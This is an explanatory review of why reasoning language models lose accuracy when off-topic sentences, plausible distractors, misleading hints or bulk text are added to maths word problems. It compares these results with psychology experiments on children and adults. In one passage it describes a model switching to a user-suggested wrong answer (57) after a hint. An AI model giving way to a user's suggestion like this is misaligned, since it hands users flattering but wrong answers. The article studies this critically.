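# Why reasoning language models can be distracted by irrelevant text, and how they compare with people

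## What reasoning models do, and what counts as irrelevant text

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. These models solve competition mathematics problems that earlier language models could not, and they often question a step in their working ("Wait, is that correct?") and then redo it. Researchers have reported that an irrelevant sentence, such as one about cats, can still change the answer despite this checking, and some have added that people would ignore it. Testing either claim requires being clear about what the models do and what text the researchers added.

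### How a model writes, and goes back

A language model handles text as tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. The prompt is all the text in front of the model when it starts to write, which means the problem, any instructions, and whatever else the user or the software has put there. From the prompt the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the input at step $t$ as

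$$s_t = [q_1, \dots, q_M, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}]$$

where the $q$'s are the $M$ tokens of the question and the $o$'s are the tokens that the model has written so far. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or runs out of its allowance.

The question stays in this sequence throughout, so even at step 5,000 the model still works from the whole prompt, including any irrelevant sentences. How much each earlier token affects the next one depends on attention, the operation by which the model weights earlier tokens. The model's own output is in the same sequence, so a mistake in the third line becomes part of the input for the fourth. The model can't cross out a line as a person working on paper can, so it can only write afterward that the line is wrong.

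The reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output, and often only a pair of tags sets it apart. It can be very long. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured average traces of 9,240 tokens for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 29,615 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on Olympiad-level problems with nothing else in the prompt.

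For concreteness, take this problem:

> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?

A trace might run: "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39. Wait, let me check the multiplication. 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48. Yes, 39." The part from "Wait" onwards is self-revision, which means going back within a trace to check, doubt or replace an earlier step. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) divides self-revision into "recheck", where the model verifies a result it already has, and "rethink", where it changes its approach or sets the problem up afresh. The example is a recheck. A rethink might reconsider whether the brother's 9 pencils came out of these boxes at all. The difference matters here because rechecking the arithmetic cannot reveal that a number should not have been used.

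### Where "wait" comes from

The best-documented account of how such models come about is that of DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text, and trained it directly by reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward for a match, along with an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The training algorithm then scored each solution against the others in its group:

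$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the tags, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. If all 16 are correct, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

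This is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. A solution that goes wrong and then recovers gets the same reward as a flawless one, which encourages the model to correct its mistakes. But a solution that finds 39 immediately and then confirms it four times also gets the same reward, so the reward does not directly distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones.

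During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its traces early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the model had learned to reflect without anyone teaching it to.

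Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and found that its responses already contained "Aha" and "wait". They also found that the training algorithm favours length, because it divides each solution's contribution by the number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. An increase in trace length during training is therefore weak evidence that the model is reflecting more.

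*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough check, tracing the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models which hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers have released every stage of training, the word was rare until they mixed reasoning traces into the data. Its frequency then jumped to about 4 per 1,000 tokens, and a later run of reinforcement learning raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. So models usually pick up the word from training data, and some reinforcement-learning recipes make it more frequent. The models studied had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may have a different history.

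Kou and colleagues also say plainly that they counted a word, and that a model can reflect without writing it. Much of the literature is less careful. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), for example, counts a response as self-reflective if it contains any keyword from a list, and "wait" made up about 97% of the instances it found in DeepSeek-R1's output. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) uses a better criterion. It notes that a model can write "Let me recheck" without rechecking anything, and it tests for real verification by whether the model changes wrong answers and keeps right ones.

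### Four kinds of added text

From here on, "irrelevant text" means text in the prompt that can be removed without changing the correct answer. Experimenters have added very different kinds of irrelevant text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended single sentences to maths problems, including the cat fact and a question of the same form as the hint below. Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, longer than *Hamlet*, before the problem and labelled it as old data. Here is the pencil problem with one addition of each kind.

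| Kind | What the experimenter adds | Wrong answer it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic sentence | "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | None in particular |
| Plausible distractor | "Five of the pencils are a little shorter than the rest." | 34, from 48 − 9 − 5 |
| Misleading hint | "Could the answer possibly be around 57?" | 57, from 48 + 9 |
| Bulk context | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays | None in particular |

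The correct answer is 39 in all four cases, but a wrong answer would mean something different in each, so an average over them would be almost impossible to interpret.

The cat sentence contains no number and has nothing to do with pencils, so if it causes errors, the mere presence of an unrelated sentence is enough to disturb the calculation. To ignore the detail about short pencils, however, the solver has to understand that length doesn't affect the count. It would be no surprise if school pupils got this wrong too. A model that answers 57 after the hint may have filtered the problem correctly and then changed its answer to match what looked like the user's opinion, which is a fault but arguably not distraction. The Shakespeare text could cause errors because of its length, whatever it is about. This condition is also the hardest to match with people, since few volunteers would read verse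 for two hours before solving a problem.

Plausible distractors are the hardest to separate from relevant text. If "a little shorter" were changed to "broken", a careful reader may well wonder whether a broken pencil still counts. A sentence that Rajeev and colleagues added to a math problem creates a similar ambiguity. In the problem, a shopkeeper named Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and earns back the opening cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be 25,000 / 10 + 1,500 = $4,000. The added sentence advises always saving at least 20% of one's earnings for future investments, and the wrong answer they report is $4,625.

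A pupil who took the last sentence as a condition of the problem would also get 4,625. If Kim sets aside 20% of her profit, only 80% is left to pay off the store, so she needs a profit of 2,500 / 0.8 = $3,125 a month, and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. Rajeev and colleagues class the sentence as a general statement that redirects focus. Under the definitions used here, it is a plausible distractor because it contains a percentage and concerns earnings, so it belongs in a different category from the sentence about cats.

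### Tripled errors, three points

The other thing to settle in advance is how to read the numbers. For DeepSeek-R1, Rajeev and colleagues give an error rate of 1.5% without added sentences and 4.5% with them. The error rate has tripled. Accuracy, meanwhile, has gone from 98.5% to 95.5%, so the distraction cost, which is accuracy without the irrelevant text minus accuracy with it, is 3 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct. The first sounds alarming and the second sounds minor, and which of them reaches the headline is mostly a matter of taste. (Their abstract speaks of an increase of more than 300%, which is a mistake: a tripling is an increase of 200%, and an increase of 300% would have brought the rate to 6%.)

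Ratios are a poor guide when the starting error rate is small. A weaker model whose error rate rises from 30% to 40% has an increase of only a third, yet it loses 10 answers in every hundred, while DeepSeek-R1 loses 3. Small starting rates also make the ratio sensitive to chance. In a test of 200 problems, an error rate of 1.5% is three wrong answers, and two more wrong by chance would raise the ratio to 1.67 without any distraction. Distraction cost is therefore the main measure in what follows. It is a net figure, though, so a distraction cost of 3 points can mean that three answers per hundred were spoiled, or that eight were spoiled and five repaired.

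The 4.5% failure rate also depends on the number of attempts, because a problem counts as failed if any one of three different added sentences produces a wrong answer. A model that erred at random on 1.5% of its attempts, whatever the prompt contained, would fail at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%. Real errors cluster on the same hard problems, so 4.4% is an upper limit on what chance alone could produce at that error rate. Even so, a fair baseline has to give the unaltered problem three attempts as well.

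### Five explanations

If some of the effect is real, why would a model that rechecks its steps not catch it? The following sections present evidence on five possible answers, and more than one may be true.

1. Revision reads the same prompt that misled the first attempt. The stray text is still in the input when the model goes back, and can do to the second pass whatever it did to the first.
2. Training taught models that everything in a problem is to be used. If practice problems seldom contain spare facts, an outcome reward will favour the habit of finding a job for each number.
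3. Extra context reduces checking. On this view, which comes from Rodionov and colleagues, the added text makes the model stop sooner after it has found an answer, so that fewer re-checks take place at all.
4. Revision mostly confirms the first answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes self-reflection at the time of answering in these terms.
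5. The added text was open to a reading on which it mattered. The model then solved a slightly different problem, as with Kim's savings, and re-checking the arithmetic would only reassure it.

These explanations make different predictions. If the cause is that the stray text stays in the prompt, deleting it before the model re-checks its answer should make the re-check more effective. If models have learned a habit of using everything in a problem, irrelevant numbers should do far more harm than remarks about cats, and training on problems with irrelevant facts should weaken the habit. Reduced checking can explain only the cases where the model checks less, not those where added text makes the trace longer. If revision is mostly confirmation, models should be just as bad at fixing errors unrelated to distraction. If the wording was ambiguous, careful people should give the same "wrong" answers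 as the models, and the effect should disappear once the wording rules out the second reading.

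## Experiments on people solving problems with irrelevant information

Testing whether people ignore an irrelevant sentence requires giving them the same problem with and without it. Psychologists have long studied irrelevant information in word problems, but usually to answer other questions, such as which children it troubles most or whether its wording matters. Several of their experiments have no version of the problem without the irrelevant text, so they lack the baseline needed to compare people with models.

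### Dutch pupils and one spare number

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, did include that baseline. She gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 48 problems on paper, over two sessions about a week apart. A third were bare sums, a third were ordinary word problems, and a third were word problems with one number the pupil didn't need.

In one of them, 684 contestants enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil has to work out how many finish (436). The altered version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. In a two-step problem, Linda earns 37 euros a day for 4 days and spends 24 euros on a box of DVDs, and the altered version mentions that there are 3 DVDs in the box. Both additions are plausible distractors. Each pupil solved problems of both types, and Hickendorff matched the arithmetic so that neither type had the easier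 sums. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Grade | One-step, plain | One-step, spare number | Cost | Two-step, plain | Two-step, spare number | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 2.7 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 7.5 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 2.5 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 3.4 |

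Pupils in every grade were less accurate on both kinds of problem when an extra number was included. Hickendorff still concludes that the extra number did not hinder them, because her test result was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

That conclusion looks too strong. On the plain word problems, the same kind of test found no significant difference between one-step and two-step problems (p = 0.081), although pupils solved 48.8% of the one-step problems and 35.6% of the two-step ones. The difference became significant when she added the problems with spare numbers, which doubled the material. Since the test can miss a gap of 13 points, it can't rule out a gap of 4. It probably missed the larger gap because her model gives each problem its own difficulty and tests whether a difference would carry over to new problems, and 16 problems of each type are few for that purpose.

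The one-step gap of 3.8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance variation among pupils, since a rough calculation from her published standard deviations and correlations puts its standard error at about 0.8 points. A spare number probably lowered these pupils' scores by 3 or 4 points on these problems, though the effect might differ on other problems.

This effect is about as large as the one Rajeev and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1, but the similarity means little because the pupils got about half of the plain one-step problems wrong, while the model got nearly all of the unaltered ones right. The added texts were also of different kinds.

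Dutch pupils may also be unusually good at ignoring irrelevant information. Hickendorff points out that schools in the Netherlands teach mathematics largely through realistic situations, so her pupils had probably met more varied word problems than children elsewhere. In *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) conclude that irrelevant information does lower students' accuracy, because students believe they should use all the numbers in a problem. This is also the second of the five explanations for the models' errors.

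### Which children are disturbed

A class average can hide children who lose much more than 4 points. In *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving*, Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues (2002) looked for such children among fourth- and fifth-graders. They compared 20 children whom teachers had rated as inattentive, based on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with 20 control children of similar IQ and schooling and the same mix of boys and girls. Each child solved 12 word problems. Four contained only the facts needed for the answer. The other eight included irrelevant information, at the beginning in four and at the end in four.

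The inattentive children did as well as the other group on the four problems without irrelevant information, but they were worse at choosing the right procedure on the problems that included it, wherever it appeared. Standard tests similarly fail to reveal this weakness in models that score close to 100% on them.

A second experiment, with 19 inattentive children and 18 controls, tested irrelevant numbers and irrelevant words separately, with six problems of each kind. With both kinds, the inattentive children made more procedural errors than the controls, while the groups differed less in calculation errors. The words disturbed the inattentive children more than the numbers did. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest that text rich in meaning is harder to suppress. If the habit of using every number were the only source of error, the irrelevant words should have done little harm, so this group's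 errors had at least one other source.

The groups are small, and the main finding is a difference between them. It doesn't show how much accuracy the control children lost, which is the figure we would want for people in general. We can also infer little about typical adults from evidence that inattentive ten-year-olds are distractible. These limits matter because researchers on language models draw on this work. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an early test of language models on school problems with irrelevant information, cites this paper.

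The evidence conflicts on whether the position of irrelevant information affects performance. In *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, Wang (2016) tested 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics. She found that position affected performance even after she controlled for arithmetic skill, reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and grade.

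In a much larger study, *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) assessed the abilities of 701 second-graders in the autumn and gave them word problems with and without irrelevant information the following spring. Arithmetic skill, earlier skill at word problems, language and working memory predicted success on both types. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find patterns and rules in diagrams, predicted success only on the problems with irrelevant information. A natural interpretation is that a child who can't infer the structure of a problem has no basis for deciding what to leave out.

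Hickendorff looked for the same pattern in her older pupils and did not find it. Pupils with better reasoning, working memory and reading comprehension, which was measured in two ways, scored higher, but none of these abilities mattered more when the problem contained an irrelevant number. The difference might be due to age or the Dutch curriculum, but nobody has shown which.

### Sketches in an elevator

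Skilled adults mostly recall the product of two small numbers instead of calculating it, and other answers associated with the same pair compete with the right one. For 7 and 9, the sum, 16, competes with the product, 63. The experiments on adults began with this idea about memory, which suggests that a story mentioning 16 might make people more likely to answer 16 instead of 63.

Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) tested how irrelevant numbers affect people solving word problems. In one example, an architect called Alexis picks up 16 sketches and rides an elevator 7 floors to a meeting. Each floor is 9 feet tall, and the reader has to say how many feet she travelled. The answer is 7 × 9 = 63, and the sketches are irrelevant. Other versions replaced 16 with a number such as 15, or had Alexis set the sketches aside instead of picking them up. The researchers expected readers to keep an object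 in mind more when the character was holding it, which they called foregrounding, so they predicted the most errors when Alexis carried exactly 16 sketches. They found this in two groups, one of 38 people and one of 21. Multiplication errors increased by about 5%.

Jarosz and Jaeger (2019), in *Inconsistent operations*, tried to reproduce the result in three larger experiments but got a different one. Describing a character picking things up made no difference on multiplication problems, but people made more errors on division problems when the character put things down or took them off. The researchers' explanation is that people associate this wording with subtraction, which can interfere with division. The effect persisted when they removed the irrelevant numbers and kept the words.

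*When Does the Story Matter* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports the most careful of these experiments. In one problem, Jane, who models wristwatches, paints 5 of her fingernails and goes to work, where she has 2 photoshoots of 3 hours each. The question is how long she worked. The answer is 6 hours, but the 5 might interfere because it is the sum of 2 and 3. In other versions, she paints 4 nails or takes the polish off. Each story appeared in every condition, a control that the 2010 experiments apparently lacked. Each student solved 48 problems. After each one, they answered a question about the story, such as what kind of model Jane was, so that the researchers could tell whether they had read all of it.

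In the first experiment, 205 students made errors on 7.2% of the multiplication problems. Neither the number nor the action had a significant effect. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data were 12.2 times more likely if the action had no effect than if it had one, and the corresponding figure for the number was 11.2. The results showed no sign of the combination effect found in 2010 or the division effect that Jarosz and Jaeger had reported.

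In the second experiment, 359 students solved versions with a number in the irrelevant sentence ("5 fingers") and versions with a word in its place ("some fingers"). They made errors on 5.4% of the multiplication problems with the number and 4.6% of those with the word. The difference just reached significance (p = 0.04), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by nearly 8 to 1. This can happen in a large sample, where a very small difference may be statistically significant and still fit "no effect" better than the range of effects allowed by the alternative hypothesis. Even if the effect is real, its estimated size is only 0.8 percentage points.

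The experiments show that it makes little difference to adults whether Jane paints or cleans her nails, or whether the sentence gives a number. They don't show how much the irrelevant sentence itself affects their performance, because every version of the problem includes it.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers dropped everyone who scored below 50%, which removed 40 of the 247 volunteers in the first experiment and 64 of the 425 in the second. Some of them were surely clicking through for course credit, but the cutoff would also have removed people whom the irrelevant details badly confused. If those details lowered scores by 10 points among the excluded sixth and had no effect on anyone else, the average drop across all volunteers would be about 1.6 points, twice the difference that the second experiment detected. Researchers do not usually discard models' worst performances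 when benchmarking them.

The other reason is that the students got practice. All 48 problems described a scene containing something irrelevant, then asked a question containing the two numbers that mattered. A student could learn within a few minutes that the scene never affected the answer. A language model that receives each problem in a separate prompt gets no such practice.

Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues sorted 1,463 of the students' errors from the two experiments by type. By far the most common was multiplying when the problem called for division, perhaps because two thirds of the problems were multiplications. Most errors on multiplication problems were ordinary slips, such as 9 × 6 = 48. Students distracted by the 5 in the photoshoot problem would have answered 5. But across both experiments, in only 7 of the 531 classified multiplication errors did students give the sum of the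 numbers they should have multiplied when the story also mentioned that sum.

### When the spare numbers fit the question

Adults can easily ignore details that are clearly unrelated to a question, but they do far worse when the irrelevant details are numbers that seem to belong in the calculation. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) told people that Joey went to the store and bought a pack of chips, then listed the prices of water ($3), chips ($1) and gum ($2) and asked how much he spent in total. The answer is $1 because Joey bought only the chips, but many people added the three prices and answered $6. Lawson and colleagues call this "mindless math", a calculation people perform because the numbers are there.

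In the first experiment, 1,794 people recruited online each answered one question. The experiment used three problems, each with easy or harder numbers. In the second problem, Billy has some pens and gives away some pencils, and the question is how many pens remain. In the third, a man packs toilet rolls into boxes and boxes into crates, and the question asks for the number of boxes, though the tempting answer is the number of crates.

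| Problem | Numbers | Correct | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3, $1, $2 | 73% | 23% |
| Chips | $1.05, $0.75, $1.70 | 58% | 37% |
| Pens | 4 pens, 2 pencils | 90% | 10% |
| Pens | 28 pens, 9 pencils | 72% | 27% |
| Toilet rolls | 10 rolls, 5 a box, 2 boxes a crate | 92% | 7% |
| Toilet rolls | 288 rolls, 12 a box, 6 boxes a crate | 72% | 24% |

The tempting answer made up 91% of the wrong answers. In the photoshoot problem, by contrast, the irrelevant number almost never became the answer. Prices fit a question about spending, and pencils are similar to pens. Whether an irrelevant number causes errors seems to depend heavily on whether it fits the question.

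Harder numbers made people more likely to do the unnecessary sum, which is odd because $3.50 takes more effort to reach than $6. Lawson and colleagues suggest that expecting a demanding calculation may distract people from understanding the question, and that doing a harder sum may also seem more impressive. The trend doesn't continue indefinitely. When they tested four sets of increasingly difficult prices in another sample, the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 46%, then rose to 52% and 63%. Very awkward numbers may prompt people to look at the question again.

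None of these experiments removes the unneeded prices, so they don't measure how much the distraction lowers accuracy either. The closest to a baseline is a later experiment with 797 people, in which half read that Joey was buying all three items. With the easiest prices, 98% of that group gave the correct total, while 66% of the people who read that he was buying only chips gave the price of the chips. With the hardest prices, the figures were 88% and 41%. This suggests that people could add the prices but had trouble deciding whether they should.

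One objection is that the chips problem is a trick. Nobody asks for a "total" when there is only one item, so a cooperative reader may assume that Joey bought everything on the list. This is the fifth explanation, that the added text could be read as relevant. Lawson and colleagues addressed part of the objection by letting 602 people choose the three prices themselves from a menu, so that they would be less inclined to read an intention into the numbers. The error was more common in this version, with 53% giving the sum when the prices were easy and 68% when they were harder. But the question still asked for a "total". The toilet-roll problem is less open to this objection because it asks plainly for boxes. About a quarter of people still gave the number of crates when the numbers were hard.

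The 602 people also reported how they had reached their answers. Among those who answered correctly, almost nine in ten said they had not added anything, and only one in ten said they had done the sum and then rejected it. So most people who got the problem right had understood it before they calculated, and few had caught the mistake by checking afterwards. Each extra reading of the first sentence was associated with roughly 1.8 times the odds of a correct answer, though this link was weaker when the prices were harder. These are people's own accounts, given after the fact, and people who reread may just be more careful.

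People can check their answer and still miss a mistake. Lawson and colleagues describe a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs $10. If they check by adding $10 and $100, they get $110, so the wrong answer seems right. (The ball costs $5 and the bat $105.) The check confirms their addition but doesn't reveal that they misread "$100 more than the ball" as "$100". Similarly, someone who re-adds the prices of water, chips and gum will get $6 again. In the terms used for reasoning traces, only a rethink would help here, not a recheck.

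### How people leave things out

In most accounts of how people solve word problems, the reader first builds a situation model, a mental picture of who has what and what happens to it, and then turns that picture into a calculation. In Maya's pencil problem, a reader with a good situation model sees that the five short pencils are still pencils, so there is no reason to subtract them.

In a shortcut that researchers call direct translation, the solver collects the numbers and picks an operation from a keyword such as "left", without picturing the situation. This works very well on ordinary school problems because they seldom contain unneeded information, but with the short pencils it can lead to the wrong answer, 34. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025), a review of how students and models solve such problems, retells the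 most famous demonstration, an old French problem. A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. In the original 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers and gave an age, such as 36. The children may have known that this was absurd but thought the teacher wanted a number.

A situation model helps the reader identify what is relevant, but the reader must also keep the rest out of mind, which psychologists call inhibition. An Italian study suggests that a reader can do one without the other. Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, screened 300 fourth-graders, then spent two school years following 15 who were poor at word problems and 18 who were good at them. The groups had similar vocabulary scores and backgrounds.

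In one test, the children listened to word problems and tried to recall only the relevant information. In a problem about four good friends at a pizzeria, the prices and the number of friends were relevant, but the pizzeria was not. Over 12 problems, the poor solvers recalled an average of 30.1 relevant items and 9.0 irrelevant ones, compared with 39.9 and 5.2 for the good solvers. Calculated from the published figures, the difference in irrelevant items is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is sizeable, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 33 children. The poor solvers then solved an average of 2.5 of the 12 problems, and the good solvers 8.8.

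The poor solvers identified relevant information almost as well as the good solvers. Passolunghi and colleagues gave the children written problems and asked them to underline what they needed. The poor solvers underlined 95% of the relevant information and the good solvers 99%. The poor solvers also underlined more of the irrelevant information, 31% against 21%, but in a group this small that difference could easily be chance. Their memory wasn't worse overall, since they repeated lists of words as well as the good solvers did.

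In another task, the children heard sentences and had to remember only the last word of each. Both groups recalled about 14 words, but the poor solvers' total included 3.6 words from elsewhere in the sentences, compared with 1.1 for the good solvers. Passolunghi and colleagues infer that the poor solvers took in the irrelevant material like the other children but then failed to suppress it.

Every problem in the study included irrelevant details, so the study can't show that the intrusions caused the wrong answers. A child who has understood a problem well will also remember the important parts better. Another possibility mentioned in the paper is that the relevant facts were weaker in the poor solvers' memory, not that the irrelevant ones were stronger.

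Adults also need inhibition for at least some problems. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* (2014) describes an experiment with problems such as this one: Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John, so how many does John have? The word "more" suggests adding, but the answer is 15. The experimenters used negative priming, a method that relies on people being slower to use a strategy just after suppressing it. They found this slowing in adults as well as children, which suggests that the adults were suppressing the urge to add even when they answered correctly. The experiment tested suppression of a misleading strategy rather than of irrelevant text, so it is only indirect evidence about distraction.

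Teachers can also try to train children to ignore irrelevant information. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, describes a 20-lesson tutoring programme in which the practice problems had no irrelevant sentences in the first five lessons and built up to four in the last five. The tutors asked the children to say what the question was and which information they needed. An outcome reward, by contrast, gives a model no direct credit for picking out the relevant facts.

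### Comparing people with models

Explanations of people's errors suggest two ways a model might go wrong. It might translate numbers directly into a calculation, or it might fail to suppress what it has identified as irrelevant. Strohmaier and colleagues argue for the first. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems, five times each, and classified the answers by hand. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems, which need only straightforward arithmetic, every time. It was also perfect on 20 problems from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, where students had averaged 41%, and on 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different stories.

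The models did much worse on problems that make no sense, such as the captain's age problem. All five refused to answer in only about a third of cases, and o3 simply calculated an answer to 29% of the problems. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models translate text directly into solutions and never build a situation model, much as some pupils do. The errors fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Their main argument is that models predict one token after another, which describes how the output appears but not what the model represents internally as it produces it.

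The refusals also came mostly on captain-type problems, which the original schoolchildren had done badly on. Those problems have been in print for decades, so the models may have been trained on them. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later models.

The more serious gap for studying distraction is that Strohmaier and colleagues, as they acknowledge, had no student data of their own. Their comparison with PISA used unaltered problems, and the captain problem has no correct numerical answer for irrelevant text to distract anyone from. None of the experiments in this section gave people and models the same problems with and without the same irrelevant text.

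Comparing published results for people and models is no substitute for testing both on the same problems, because the human results depend so much on who took part and how. In three samples, 73%, 66% and 58% of answers to the chips problem with the easiest prices were correct, with slight changes of wording between samples. People in the first sample earned $0.18 for the task. Their error rate is better evidence of how hurried readers perform than of how a careful person would perform with unlimited time, and the careful person is arguably the better match for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. A fair test would give people and models the same pairs of problems, present each problem on its own so that people can't learn the pattern, and report the results before and after any exclusions.

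It would also need to include text unrelated to the problem's story, like the cat fact that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems. These experiments barely test such text. The countries in the cycling race, the nail polish and the price of gum all belong to their stories, and none of this work measures how much an unrelated sentence distracts people.

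## Experiments that add an off-topic sentence or a hint to a maths problem

Researchers were adding irrelevant sentences to maths problems before reasoning models existed. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Freda Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and added one sentence to each, just before the question. They called this test GSM-IC.

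### One sentence, two older models

In one of the problems, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The extra sentence might give her father's shoe size, which Shi and colleagues class as off-topic, or the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, which they class as in-topic, presumably because it also involves a ride. They varied the names and numbers to produce 58,052 altered problems and tested models on 4,000 of them.

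The models, OpenAI's Codex and text-davinci-003, were not reasoning models. They wrote a few lines of working, imitating a solved example in the prompt. Codex's score fell from 95% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered ones, and text-davinci-003's fell from 80% to 68.4%.

Part of that drop may not be due to distraction. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt got 95% of these right, but only about 60% of an unselected set of GSM8K problems. A model can solve a borderline problem by luck, and keeping only solved problems favours these lucky successes. The model may then fail the same problems after any change of wording. Rewording each problem without adding anything would have shown how much of the drop came from this selection effect.

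The selection of problems affects comparisons between kinds of sentence less, because they all start from the same pool of problems. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an in-topic one. Its accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character, such as Jeanne's father, and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the spare number made less difference, with accuracy at 70.2% when it was similar to the numbers in the problem and 74.6% when it wasn't. So the sentences lowered accuracy more when they were closer to the story, much as people did worse when spare numbers fitted the question. Most of the off-topic sentences also contained a number, unlike the fact about cats, so even the 80.7% figure doesn't isolate the effect of unrelated text.

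A habit of using every number in a problem would explain only some of the errors. In another problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year ($48). The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model used the 10 and answered $960, which such a habit would explain. With another, it left out the 10 but also didn't account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

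Shi and colleagues then had Codex solve each problem 20 times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. With this majority vote, Codex solved 96% of the original problems and 88.1% of the altered ones, so the drop in accuracy from the distraction shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, although some of these correct answers were probably lucky, since the answers are mostly small whole numbers.

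All 20 attempts used the same prompt, including the stray sentence, and the most common answer was still usually right. The sentence makes an error more likely but usually doesn't force one. This bears on the explanation that revision fails because the stray text is still in the prompt. However, a reasoning model that goes back over its work is in a worse position than one that starts again, because its context also contains its own earlier steps.

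Telling Codex in the prompt to feel free to ignore irrelevant information also raised its accuracy, from 72.4% to 77.8%. Some of its errors may therefore have come from treating every sentence as relevant, which is a sensible assumption about most school problems.

With the standard prompt, Codex solved every altered version of only 6% of the 100 base problems, which looks much worse than the other results from this work. But each problem had about 40 versions, and a model that failed at random on 1% of its attempts would still get at least one version wrong on about a third of the problems. Requiring success on every version makes even a model that rarely fails look fragile, and the same arithmetic affects the best-known result on reasoning models.

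### Thirteen models and a pile of documents

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, tested thirteen newer models on GSM8K problems with four kinds of added text. Only one, OpenAI's o1-preview, was a reasoning model. With what they call "irrelevant context", o1-preview lost 3.6 points, while the nine other models they could test lost between 39 and 84.

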